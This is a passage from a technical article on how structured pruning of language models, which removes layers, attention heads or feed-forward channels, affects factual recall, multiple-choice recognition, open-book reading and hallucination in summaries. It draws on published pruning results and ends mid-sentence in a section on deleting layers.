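# How structured pruning of large language models affects factual accuracy and long-form generation quality

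## How layers and channels are removed from a language model

Structured pruning shrinks a trained language model by deleting whole parts of it, such as layers or slices of the matrices inside them. The result is an ordinary model of the same kind with fewer parameters, so it needs less memory and usually runs faster. Researchers and companies use pruning to fit models onto cheaper hardware, and they usually retrain the model afterwards to recover some of the ability it lost. A model missing a quarter of its layers may no longer produce facts that the original produced reliably, or it may begin a long answer well and then repeat one phrase until it reaches the length limit. Standard test scores don't always reveal these failures.

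### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the vector has 2,048 entries, and this length is the model's width. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back onto it, so layer $i$ receives $x_i$ and passes on

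$$x_{i+1} = x_i + f_i(x_i).$$

The vector is a running total, so a layer can be deleted without changing the shape of any other matrix. The deletion removes one term from the sum, and the next layer receives a somewhat different total of the same length.

Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions: for each token it computes a weight for every earlier token and adds in a blend of their contents in those proportions. A layer does this several times in parallel, with separate matrices each time, and each parallel copy is an attention head. The other part is the feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. In Llama and many other current models it is "gated":

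$$h = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

In Llama-3.2-1B, $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ each expand the vector from 2,048 numbers to 8,192. SiLU pushes strongly negative numbers towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The sign $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two expanded vectors, so the gate vector scales each entry of the up vector. $W_{\text{down}}$ then reduces the product to 2,048 numbers. The 8,192 positions in the middle are the block's channels, which many papers call neurons.

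After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 40% and "Sydney" 35% as the next word after "The capital of Australia is". Greedy decoding writes "Canberra" every time, and sampling writes "Sydney" about one time in three. If pruning shifts the probabilities slightly so that "Sydney" becomes more likely than "Canberra", greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time. After each step, the model appends the chosen token to the text and reads it as input for the next one, so an early error stays in the input for the rest of the answer.

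The usual quick check on a pruned model is its perplexity on a fixed text. For a text of $N$ tokens, this is $\exp\big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ln p_t\big)$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The original LLaMA-7B scores 12.62 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) considers perplexity unreliable for compressed models because it measures how likely the model finds each token of existing text, not whether the model's own output is coherent.

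### Whole units or scattered weights

Depth pruning deletes entire layers, including their attention and feed-forward blocks. Width pruning keeps all the layers but deletes attention heads or feed-forward channels within them. A few methods also shorten the vector passed between layers, which shrinks every matrix in the model. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) tried this on LLaMA models in *LLM-Pruner* and found it much more harmful than removing heads and channels, because it necessarily prunes the first and last layers, which the model depends on most.

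Unstructured pruning methods such as SparseGPT and Wanda set scattered individual weights to zero without changing the size of any matrix. Semi-structured pruning does the same in a small fixed pattern, such as two zeros in every group of four. On ordinary hardware the zeros save no time, because a graphics processor's standard routines multiply every entry of a matrix, including zeros. Saving time requires special sparse software or chips with circuits for the pattern, which some Nvidia chips have for two in four. Structured pruning needs neither, because deleting a channel or a layer leaves a smaller model that runs on the same dense-matrix routines as any other. *LILA* (2026), a paper on removing whole neurons, makes this argument for structured pruning.

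The difference between unstructured and structured pruning also matters for accuracy. An unstructured method can remove the least important weights one at a time, whereas deleting one feed-forward channel of Llama-3.2-1B removes 6,144 weights together, including any useful ones. So a finding that a model keeps its knowledge with half its weights set to zero does not show that it would do so with half its layers removed.

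Depth pruning is also coarse. Each layer in a 32-layer model holds about 3% of the weights, so the model can only shrink in steps of that size. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026) reports that structured pruning methods miss their target size by as much as 33%, and proposes removing large components first and then trimming the width to reach the target.

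### One feed-forward block, before and after

Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, narrowed the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.2-1B in steps. Each block has three matrices of 2,048 × 8,192 weights, which is 16.8 million per matrix and about 50.3 million in total. At the 40% setting, Martra deleted 3,276 of the 8,192 channels. This shrank each matrix to 2,048 × 4,916, or 10.1 million weights, and the block to about 30.2 million.

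That removes about 20 million weights per layer, or 322 million across the model's 16 layers. The original model has about 1.2 billion weights, so "40% pruning" here shrinks it by only about a quarter, because the attention matrices and the vocabulary table keep their size. Depending on the paper, a pruning percentage may refer to layers, channels or all weights, so two models with the same label can have lost quite different amounts.

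The same channels must be removed from all three matrices. Entry 500 of the up list is multiplied only by entry 500 of the gate list, and row 500 of $W_{\text{down}}$ was trained on their product. Deleting channel 500 from the gate alone would make the two lists different lengths, so the multiplication could not run. Deleting the same number of channels from each matrix but choosing them separately is an error that is harder to notice. The shapes match and the program runs, but surviving up entries get multiplied by gate entries from unrelated channels.

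Ma and colleagues pruned 20% of LLaMA-7B using each matrix's own scores, without matching the removals across matrices. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 68,378, against 19.09 when they deleted matched groups. The unmatched model did worse than guessing uniformly among LLaMA's 32,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 32,000. Even after retraining, its perplexity was 13,307, against 17.58 for the matched version. Removing an attention head also requires matching, because its slices of the query, key, value and output matrices have to be removed together. *LLM-Pruner* automates this by tracing which parts depend on each other and treating each connected group as one unit.

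### Scoring what to delete

*TriSP* (2026) groups structured pruning methods by how they rank units for removal and whether they retrain the model afterward. Methods can rank a unit by how it changes the vector passed between layers, by its effect on the model's errors, or by the weights alone.

For whole layers a common score is Block Influence, from Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*. They ran sample text through the model, recorded the running vector of every token $t$ on its way into each layer, $x_{i,t}$, and computed

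$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\cos\big(x_{i,t},\,x_{i+1,t}\big), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the sample, and the cosine is of the angle between a layer's input and output vectors. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction has a cosine near 1 and a score near 0. The method deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

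Deep layers tend to score low, and Men and colleagues give a geometric reason. The running total's length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each layer's own contribution stays about the same size, so later layers change the total's direction less. For example, adding a contribution of length 1 at right angles to a total of length 2 gives a cosine of 0.894 and a score of 0.106. Adding it to a total of length 10 gives a score of 0.005. Their proof covers only models with random, untrained weights, though they observed the same high similarity in trained ones. The last layer is an exception. Deleting it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37, nearly all of it due to the feed-forward block (12.35 with only that removed, 7.65 with only the attention removed). They suspect that the final block is really part of the output stage.

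Block Influence averages over tokens, so it can miss layers that matter for factual recall. A layer will get a low score if it changes the hidden state a lot at a few tokens, such as where the model recalls a date from a name, but barely changes it elsewhere.

The Taylor score asks more directly what the model would lose. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes it by approximately

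$$\mathcal{L}(w) - \mathcal{L}(0) \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w - \tfrac{1}{2}H w^2,$$

where the derivative is the gradient, already available from ordinary training software, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss. Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used this approach in 1989 to prune far smaller networks. Their successors usually dropped the gradient term, on the ground that a fully trained model sits where the gradient is about zero. Ma and colleagues pointed out that this holds only on the training data. On other text the gradient is not zero, and the cheap first term becomes usable by itself. For a unit $G$, an attention head or a channel, the score is then

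$$I_G = \sum_{w\in G}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\,w\right|.$$

Each weight's contribution to the importance score is its value multiplied by its gradient. A large weight can therefore matter less than a small one: a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.001 contributes only 0.002, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 contributes 0.01. All the scores can be computed from one backward pass through the model.

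In tests by Ma and colleagues, cutting 20% of LLaMA-7B by this score gave a perplexity of 19.09 before any retraining. Adding an estimate of the curvature term made no real difference (19.77). Deleting groups at random gave 27.51, and deleting those with the smallest weights was far worse, at 582.

Taylor scores describe the intact model and become outdated as pruning proceeds. When Salim and colleagues rescored the surviving units after pruning, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.95 to 0.98 after a 10% cut but only 0.69 to 0.77 after a 50% cut. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Local to Global*, therefore prune in small steps. They also rank heads and channels across the whole model, whereas Salim and colleagues rank them only within each layer. Wang, Diao and colleagues report the clearest gains at cuts of 40 to 50%.

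Peak-to-peak magnitude needs no text at all. For each feed-forward channel $j$, Martra took the spread of its incoming weights in both matrices and added the two:

$$S_j = \Big(\max_k W^{\text{gate}}_{kj} + \big|\min_k W^{\text{gate}}_{kj}\big|\Big) + \Big(\max_k W^{\text{up}}_{kj} + \big|\min_k W^{\text{up}}_{kj}\big|\Big).$$

The peak-to-peak score adds the range of a channel's gate weights to the range of its up weights. If the gate weights run from −0.3 to 0.5 and the up weights from −0.2 to 0.4, the channel scores 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. The lowest-scoring channels are removed, and because each channel has one score for both matrices, the same channels go from each. It is hard to say why this score works better than other summaries of the same weights, but it did in Martra's trials. After a 10% cut to Llama-3.2-1B, three alternatives, including the ordinary length of the weight vector, raised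 perplexity on one test by thousands of per cent. With the peak-to-peak score, perplexity on WikiText rose from 11.57 to 17.50, still a heavy loss for removing a tenth of the channels.

Block Influence and the Taylor score are computed on a small sample of text called the calibration data, which is used only to measure which units are active or useful, not for training. Ma and colleagues chose which fifth of LLaMA-7B to remove using ten passages from a corpus of books, each at most 128 tokens long, or about three printed pages in total. A channel that the model needs only for a chemical formula has almost no effect on the loss over such a sample, so its score will be close to zero.

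Pruning works better when the calibration sample matches the model's intended use. Salim and colleagues compared book text with school mathematics problems, using 32 examples per dataset, and found that problems from the target subject guided pruning best. Wang and colleagues report substantially better mathematics scores for two reasoning models when the calibration text was mathematical. A short sample can't match general knowledge in the same way, because it can't cover every fact users might ask about.

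### What the cut saves in time

If every layer takes equally long, removing a quarter of them should raise speed to at most 1/0.75, or 1.33, times the original. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, came close to that limit with two widely used open models, reaching about 1.3 times the original throughput. The memory needed for the Llama model fell from 14.96 to 11.71 gigabytes. Gains also vary with the hardware. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more than proportional speedup of 1.36 times from a 20% cut on a consumer graphics card, but smaller gains on a data-centre chip. This is probably because a smaller model frees memory on a small card, leaving room to serve more requests at once.

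| Model | What was cut | Speed relative to the original | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 25% of layers | 1.30× (35.73 to 46.30 tokens per second) | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 25% of layers | 1.31× (38.47 to 50.38 tokens per second) | Shrestha and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, stored at low precision | 25% of layers | 1.16× | Men and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | 20% of weights, as heads and channels | 1.18× (69.32 to 58.55 seconds) | Ma and colleagues |
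| LLaMA-7B, consumer card | 20%; 50% | 1.36×; 2.20× | *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one request at a time | 40% of feed-forward channels | 0.89× (824 to 929 milliseconds) | Martra |

In the last row, Martra's narrowed model took longer to answer a single request, although it used 17% less energy per token. Martra suspects that hardware or cache effects caused the uneven timings, and found that throughput held up when the model handled eight requests together. Width pruning speeds up models less reliably than depth pruning. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compared both on Llama-2-7B and found that removing more layers steadily raised throughput and reduced delay, while narrowing layers gave limited gains. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* attributes the small speedups to the irregular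 matrix sizes left by width methods that remove a different number of channels from each layer.

### Terms for the retraining

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model, usually on a modest set of prompts and answers. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use low-rank adapters, or LoRA. This method freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $\Delta W = PQ$, where $P$ and $Q$ are long, thin matrices. A rank-16 adapter for one of the narrowed 2,048 × 4,916 Llama matrices above has 16 × (2,048 + 4,916), or about 111,000, trainable numbers instead of 10 million. After training, the user can add $PQ$ to $W$, so the model is no larger than before. Ma and colleagues retrained their pruned models this way in three hours on one graphics card, with about 50,000 examples. QLoRA does the same but stores the frozen weights at low precision, typically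 four bits each, which let Shrestha and colleagues retrain pruned models of seven and eight billion weights on a single 80-gigabyte card.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. After pruning, the natural teacher is the original model. Usually, both models read the same text, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. This gives the student much more information than the single correct token would. The text can come from a fixed dataset or from the teacher, for example. In on-policy distillation, the pruned model writes the text and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities for it. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this form because a model damaged by pruning makes mistakes in contexts that a well-written dataset doesn't contain.

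## Recalling a fact, choosing it from a list and reading it from a text

"Factual accuracy" can refer to three abilities, and pruning doesn't damage them equally. Factual recall, which closed-book tests measure, means writing an answer from the weights alone, with no source text or answer options. Recognition means picking the right answer from a list. Reading, which open-book tests measure, means finding the answer in a passage included in the prompt, and a model can do this even if it never learned the fact.

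### One question in three forms

*Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a trivia question asking who was the man behind The Chipmunks, the cartoon singing group. In the closed-book form, the prompt contains only the question. The sample answer is fluent but wrong, naming a David Sarge, founder of a virtual real estate company. In the open-book form, a film-database entry for *Alvin and the Chipmunks* precedes the question. The entry mentions a struggling songwriter named Dave Seville, and the model answers "Dave Seville". Seville was the stage name of the group's creator, Ross Bagdasarian, but the entry describes a character in a 2007 film, so the model could give the expected answer without having stored anything about the real man.

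A multiple-choice version would list four names labelled A to D, perhaps Walt Disney, Dave Seville, Jim Henson and Chuck Jones. The model passes if it gives Seville's option the highest probability, even if it would have written "David Sarge" without the options. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned models on the same questions in both forms and found that they often picked correct answers that they no longer wrote when given no options.

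Chatbot users seldom list possible answers with their questions, so recognition matters mostly in tests. A chatbot depends on recall when it has no search tool, and largely on reading when it looks up documents first.

The scores also have different floors. Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and almost nothing on a closed-book one, so the same damage looks smaller in a multiple-choice score. A rough correction subtracts the guessing score $c$ from both results before dividing:

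$$r = \frac{s_{\text{pruned}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}.$$

Guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test, so a model that falls from 80% to 52.5% keeps 66% of its score but only half of its margin above guessing. Closed-book scores can instead understate what a model knows, because most closed-book tests require an exact match with an accepted answer and may count a right answer in unexpected wording as wrong.

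### How much pruning each ability tolerates

The distinction between recall and reading entered pruning research mainly through *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023). They used SparseGPT to prune four open models of 13 to 33 billion weights, two from Meta's LLaMA family and two from its older OPT family. The pruning was unstructured, and they did not retrain the models afterwards. Each prompt began with one solved example, the model answered by greedy decoding, and only exact matches counted as correct. For each test, they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove while keeping the four models' average accuracy within 5% of the original. The 5% is relative, so an average accuracy of 60% could fall to 57%.

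| Test | What the prompt supplies | Largest cut within the 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | the question only | 30% |
| WebQuestions | the question only | 40% |
| TriviaQA, 881 questions | the question and a passage with the answer | 50% |
| Natural Questions | the question and a passage with the answer | 60% |
| DisentQA | the question and a passage supporting an invented answer | 70% |

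DisentQA tests whether a model reads the answer from the passage or remembers it, which an ordinary open-book score can't show. The passage contradicts the fact the model would have met in training, and only the passage's invented answer counts as correct. Pruning sometimes improved accuracy on this test, by 9.7% for OPT-30B at one pruning level.

The order of the thresholds is more reliable than their exact values. Jin and colleagues report cuts in steps of ten percentage points, and the tests use different questions. Only TriviaQA appears in both closed-book and open-book form, and the open-book version keeps 881 of the 7,993 questions, those whose passages fit into the model's input. When they repeated the experiment with Wanda, the thresholds for TriviaQA were 30% closed-book and 40% open-book. For two versions of Pythia-12B, another open model, they were 20% and 30%. Recall deteriorated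 before reading every time, but in the repeats the gap was only one step.

The rise in perplexity was little warning that the loss in recall was about to exceed the tolerance. At a 30% cut, just before that happened, LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen from 6.6 to 6.8 and OPT-30B's from 10.9 to 11.0.

Jin and colleagues suspect that the number of weights a model needs to store facts grows with the number of independent facts, whereas a small shared mechanism may be enough to use what is in the prompt. They didn't test this directly, but another of their experiments is consistent with it. They showed the models 32 lists of four whole numbers, each labelled according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a new list, a task where world knowledge doesn't help. The models stayed within the tolerance at cuts of 60 to 70%, depending on the type of rule.

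Two of their side experiments come closer to structured pruning. In the first, they removed individual weights from either the feed-forward blocks or the attention layers of LLaMA-13B. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while on the number-labelling task the two had about the same effect. If the same holds when whole channels are removed, narrowing the feed-forward blocks should hurt recall in particular. The second experiment compared unpruned OPT models of different sizes. Going from 30 to 13 billion weights already lowered accuracy by more than 5% on the closed-book tests, but on the open-book ones a 6.7-billion model stayed within the tolerance. Structured pruning also produces a smaller ordinary model, so this comparison may be the better guide to it, although none of these small models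 was cut from a larger one.

Jaiswal and colleagues reached similar results with LLM-KICK, a set of tests for compressed models. They pruned Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, with SparseGPT, with Wanda and by removing the smallest weights, all without retraining. They also allowed a 5% loss. On FreebaseQA, a closed-book set of trivia questions with human-checked answers, several of the unstructured methods stayed within that tolerance at cuts of up to 20 to 25%. None did at 30 to 35%, although perplexity showed no significant change until 45 to 60%.

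On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the tolerable cut was similar, about 20 to 40%. Beyond that, scores fell more gently, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to the format, since the model has to select an answer rather than produce one. Guessing also scores about 25%, which probably explains part of the gentler decline. Pruning did less harm when the model could read from a text. With retrieved documents in the prompt, the 7-billion-weight Vicuna stayed within the tolerance on TriviaQA up to a cut of about 40%, and the 13-billion-weight version up to about 50%.

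Vicuna-13B with all but 7 billion of its weights set to zero scored 46.3% on MMLU at best, slightly below the 46.7% scored by the ordinary Vicuna-7B.

### The collapse on FreebaseQA

*LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) reports the steepest fall in recall. They applied a 4:8 pattern, which sets four of every eight consecutive weights to zero, to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Without any retraining, its accuracy on all 20,358 questions of FreebaseQA fell from 50.56% to 1.33%. On MMLU it fell from 77.38% to 36.29%.

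| Model | Pruning | FreebaseQA (recall) | MMLU (recognition) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 50.56% | 77.38% | 9.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4:8 pattern | 1.33% | 36.29% | 60.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2:4 pattern | 0.22% | 31.35% | 103.01 |
| Qwen3-8B | zeros placed by an AI agent | 25.16% | 56.67% | 19.06 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 32.43% | 71.29% | 13.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4:8 pattern | 0.51% | 29.24% | 81.28 |
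| Qwen3-4B | zeros placed by an AI agent | 2.08% | 44.43% | 39.40 |

Under the 4:8 pattern, the larger model kept 3% of its recall score and 47% of its MMLU score. Much of that 47% reflects the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. The model kept only 22% of its original margin above that level, so recognition was also severely damaged, though less than recall.

Kodathala and Vunnam call these patterns structured pruning, and they report in their abstract a near-total collapse in factual question answering under structured methods. LLM-KICK uses the same label. A 4:8 pattern is more commonly called semi-structured, because it leaves every layer, attention head and channel in place. The 1.33% figure therefore doesn't show how much recall a model loses when pruning removes a quarter of its layers.

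The result is also not typical of semi-structured pruning, because Kodathala and Vunnam used a crude rule that removes the smallest weights in each group. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of applying the 2:4 pattern to Llama-2-7B. Removing the smallest weights raised perplexity from 6.49 to 78.29, while SparseGPT raised it only to 10.79. In Kodathala and Vunnam's test, perplexity rose from 9.72 to 60.67, which means the pruned model is bad at predicting any text. Some of its wrong answers may come from a general breakdown in writing, and the scores can't separate that from the loss of particular facts.

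The agent in the table is a Google Gemini model that Kodathala and Vunnam used to decide, step by step, how many weights to remove from each part of the network. A program undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. At about the same total cut, this unstructured version of Qwen3-8B kept half of its recall. With Qwen3-4B, the same procedure preserved almost no accuracy on FreebaseQA but a good deal on MMLU.

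They left out unstructured pruning as a comparison because earlier work had found it even worse for factual knowledge. They cite LLM-KICK, in which Jaiswal and colleagues found the reverse. Unstructured models in that study stayed within the 5% tolerance when lightly pruned, while no model pruned in a fixed pattern did so on any of the tests.

### Why pruned models invent less in summaries

Chrysostomou and colleagues found that, despite such losses, pruned models made up less information in summaries than the original models did. They had five models (Llama-2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B and OPT-IML 30B) summarise documents from five datasets, including news articles, legal terms of service and reports of medical trials. They pruned the models with SparseGPT and Wanda, removing half the weights in either an unstructured or a 2:4 pattern.

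Two kinds of automatic score estimated how well the document supported each summary. SummaC uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. It finds the best match in the document for each summary sentence and combines the results into one score. HaRiM+ compares how probable each word of the summary is with and without the document. Chrysostomou and colleagues divided the original model's score by the pruned model's, so a ratio below 1 means that the pruned model stayed closer to the document. The pruned model scored significantly better in 284 of 300 comparisons. With Llama-2-13B under Wanda's 2:4 pattern, one SummaC ratio averaged 0.61.

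Human readers confirmed this for one of the two models they checked. They compared summaries of 100 news articles without knowing which model had written which:

| Which summary had more ... | Llama-2-7B, original | Llama-2-7B, pruned | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsupported content | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| missing information | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

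The drop in invented content is large for Llama-2-7B, but the difference for Mistral 7B is only two summaries in a hundred, which could easily be chance. The pruned versions of both models left out more and repeated more, and the readers found their summaries less faithful to the article's overall meaning.

Chrysostomou and colleagues think pruning removes stored knowledge, which forces the model to rely more on the source document when it summarizes. They measured how many words and phrases each summary shared with its source. Models pruned by 50% had more overlap than the original models, and across pruning levels, more overlap was correlated with less estimated hallucination. The correlation was as strong as −0.97 for Mistral 7B under SparseGPT. Part of this correlation comes from how hallucination is scored, because a sentence copied from the document is always fully supported by it.

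Copying doesn't fully explain the drop in hallucination. In the Llama-2 models, estimated hallucination fell from the start of pruning, but overlap with the source also fell until about 30% of the weights had been removed, and rose only after that. The study also excluded Falcon 7B and OPT-IML 1.3B because pruning had damaged their language too badly, so the result applies to models that can still write.

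Fewer hallucinations in summaries are compatible with a loss of recall, because any claim the document doesn't support counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. If a model summarised the film-database entry on the Chipmunks and added that Ross Bagdasarian created them, readers would have to mark a correct fact as unsupported. A model that has lost the fact can't add it. In a closed-book test there is no document, and the same loss leads to a wrong answer. OPT-30B's gain on passages that contradict its training is consistent with this explanation.

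LLM-KICK also includes a summarisation test, judged by the language model GPT-4. Vicuna-7B's summaries stayed consistent and relevant after unstructured pruning, but their quality dropped more sharply for news stories longer than about 790 words. Pruning may therefore harm even a model's ability to use a text it is given, if that text is long.

### Recall in models that lost layers or channels

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, conclude that compression largely preserves factual recall, but their knowledge score averages multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, so it measures recognition. Recall can fall while recognition barely changes, even without pruning. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut a model's TriviaQA score from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts hardly changed. Since most structurally pruned models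 are retrained to some extent, part of their recall loss may come from the retraining rather than the missing layers.

Few closed-book results exist for structurally pruned models. The fullest set is in *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on three small models pruned from a parent with 24 billion weights. Mistral AI pruned the parent to 14 billion weights, that model to 8 billion, and the 8-billion model to 3 billion. Each time, it reduced depth by dropping the layers that least increased the magnitude of the vector passing through them. It then reduced width by giving that vector fewer entries and removing the least active feed-forward channels. After each cut, it trained the smaller model by distillation from the parent.

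The table gives accuracy in per cent, with retention in brackets. RACE is a set of multiple-choice questions about passages from school English exams, so it tests reading and recognition together.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, 24 billion weights | 34.4 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 52.1 |
| 14 billion | 29.9 (87%) | 74.9 (94%) | 79.4 (98%) | 52.3 (100%) |
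| 8 billion | 25.8 (75%) | 68.1 (86%) | 76.1 (94%) | 49.7 (95%) |
| 3 billion | 21.9 (64%) | 59.2 (75%) | 70.7 (87%) | 49.3 (95%) |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are run here with five solved examples in the prompt and presumably without source passages, as is usual in such tables. As in the unstructured pruning experiments, recall declines most and reading least. This order holds after correcting for guessing, after which the smallest model keeps 82% of the original model's score on MMLU and 90% on RACE, against 75% and 64% on the two recall tests.

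These numbers don't isolate the effect of pruning, because the models had already been retrained on one to three trillion tokens. Even after this much training, recall was further behind than recognition.

A smaller model may also have room for fewer facts, however it was made, but size isn't the only influence. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model of similar size to the largest Ministral, scored 78.8% on TriviaQA, against the Ministral's 74.9%. On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, Gemma scored 76.6% and the Ministral 82.0%, so the model with the better multiple-choice score had the weaker recall.

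Other work on structured pruning is less informative on this question. *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) cut a 7-billion-weight model to 2.7 and 1.3 billion and measured factual knowledge on Natural Questions, with 32 solved examples. It mainly compares the pruned models with other models of about the same size, which helps someone deciding how to make a small model but doesn't isolate how much of the parent's recall survived. *DRPruning* (2024) used the same target sizes and also tested on TriviaQA.

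Many evaluations do not test recall. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), on Nvidia's Minitron models, lists tests of exam knowledge, common sense, code, mathematics and summarisation, but neither TriviaQA nor Natural Questions. *Small LLMs* (2026) compares a Llama-3.1-8B pruned to half its size with models trained from scratch, using perplexity and eight tests that supply the possible answers. A method could do well on all of these tests and still produce a model that gets many more facts wrong when asked directly.

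*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) examines how removing attention heads affects a narrower kind of recall. It counts how many training passages a model can continue word for word after seeing the first few tokens, for example 32. Removing the heads that mattered least for a chosen benchmark cut this count substantially in GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, while the benchmark score held steady or improved. This is only indirect evidence about facts, because reciting a passage isn't the same as answering a question about it.

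The experiment also included a control that removed heads at random. Given 32-token openings, the randomly pruned GPT-2-XL reproduced 330 passages, fewer than the 473 it reproduced when the heads were carefully selected. But its perplexity on WikiText had risen from 10.08 to 146.82, so it could hardly write ordinary text either. A low recall score is hard to interpret without checking that the pruned model still produces normal language.

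## What is lost with layers and what with channels

Depth pruning and width pruning can remove the same number of weights but leave very different models. Deleting a layer removes a whole step of the computation, while narrowing a layer keeps the step but reduces its capacity. Depth pruning should therefore do more harm to tasks that need many steps, such as long calculations. Which method should do more harm to factual recall depends on where in the network the model stores facts.

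### Where the facts might be

The best-known account puts them in the feed-forward blocks. Call channel $j$'s column in the gate matrix $g_j$, its column in the up matrix $u_j$ and its row in $W_{\text{down}}$ $v_j$. The block's formula then becomes a sum over channels:

$$h = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = (x\cdot u_j)\,\mathrm{SiLU}(x\cdot g_j).$$

Each channel compares the incoming vector with stored patterns and, when the match is strong, adds a fixed vector $v_j$ to the running total. The channel resembles an entry in a lookup table, with the patterns as the key and $v_j$ as the value.

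Mor Geva and colleagues proposed this interpretation in 2021, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, for a simpler block without a gate. They picked 160 channels from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and had people read the passages that activated each one most strongly. The readers found a recurring pattern for every channel. In lower layers the patterns were mostly in wording, such as a shared last word, and in upper layers they were more often in meaning, such as a common topic. This is good evidence that channels respond to recognisable patterns, but weaker evidence that they store facts, because a channel can respond to a topic without holding any fact about it.

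In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues went further by intervening in GPT-2 XL's computation. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model no longer favoured "Seattle". They then put back the original internal vectors a few at a time to see which ones restored the answer. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had an especially large effect at the last token of the name. The team could also change a fact by rewriting one feed-forward matrix.

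Causal tracing gives stronger evidence than Geva's because it tests causes, but it doesn't settle where a fact is stored. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits often worked just as well in layers where tracing had found little effect. Tracing may show where recall passes through the model without showing which weights hold the fact.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge a language model can store. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information there was to learn, and found a limit of about two bits per weight. At that rate, the 322 million weights that Martra's 40% setting removes from Llama-3.2-1B could have held up to about 644 million bits.

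The capacity argument is the best reason to expect some loss of recall from any large cut. It gives no reason to prefer cutting layers to cutting channels, because models without feed-forward blocks came close to the same ceiling. The ceiling is also of little use for predicting how pruning affects a model well below it. Models reached the two-bit figure only after about a thousand exposures to each biography, and many facts on the web appear far less often than that.

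*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Xinyuan Song et al., 2025) places retrieval and knowledge mostly in shallow layers and reasoning in deeper ones. The evidence comes from deleting layers and measuring the damage. Pruning research reached the same idea by the same method, so the two lines of work share a weakness.

### Deleting layers

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if a model does no worse on a question-answering test after losing a layer, its answers did not depend on that layer's weights. They deleted blocks of consecutive layers, choosing the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar direction. Block Influence also compares the directions of input and output vectors, but Gromov and colleagues made the comparison across several layers at once,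 and only at the last token of each passage, because only that token's vector depends on the whole text.

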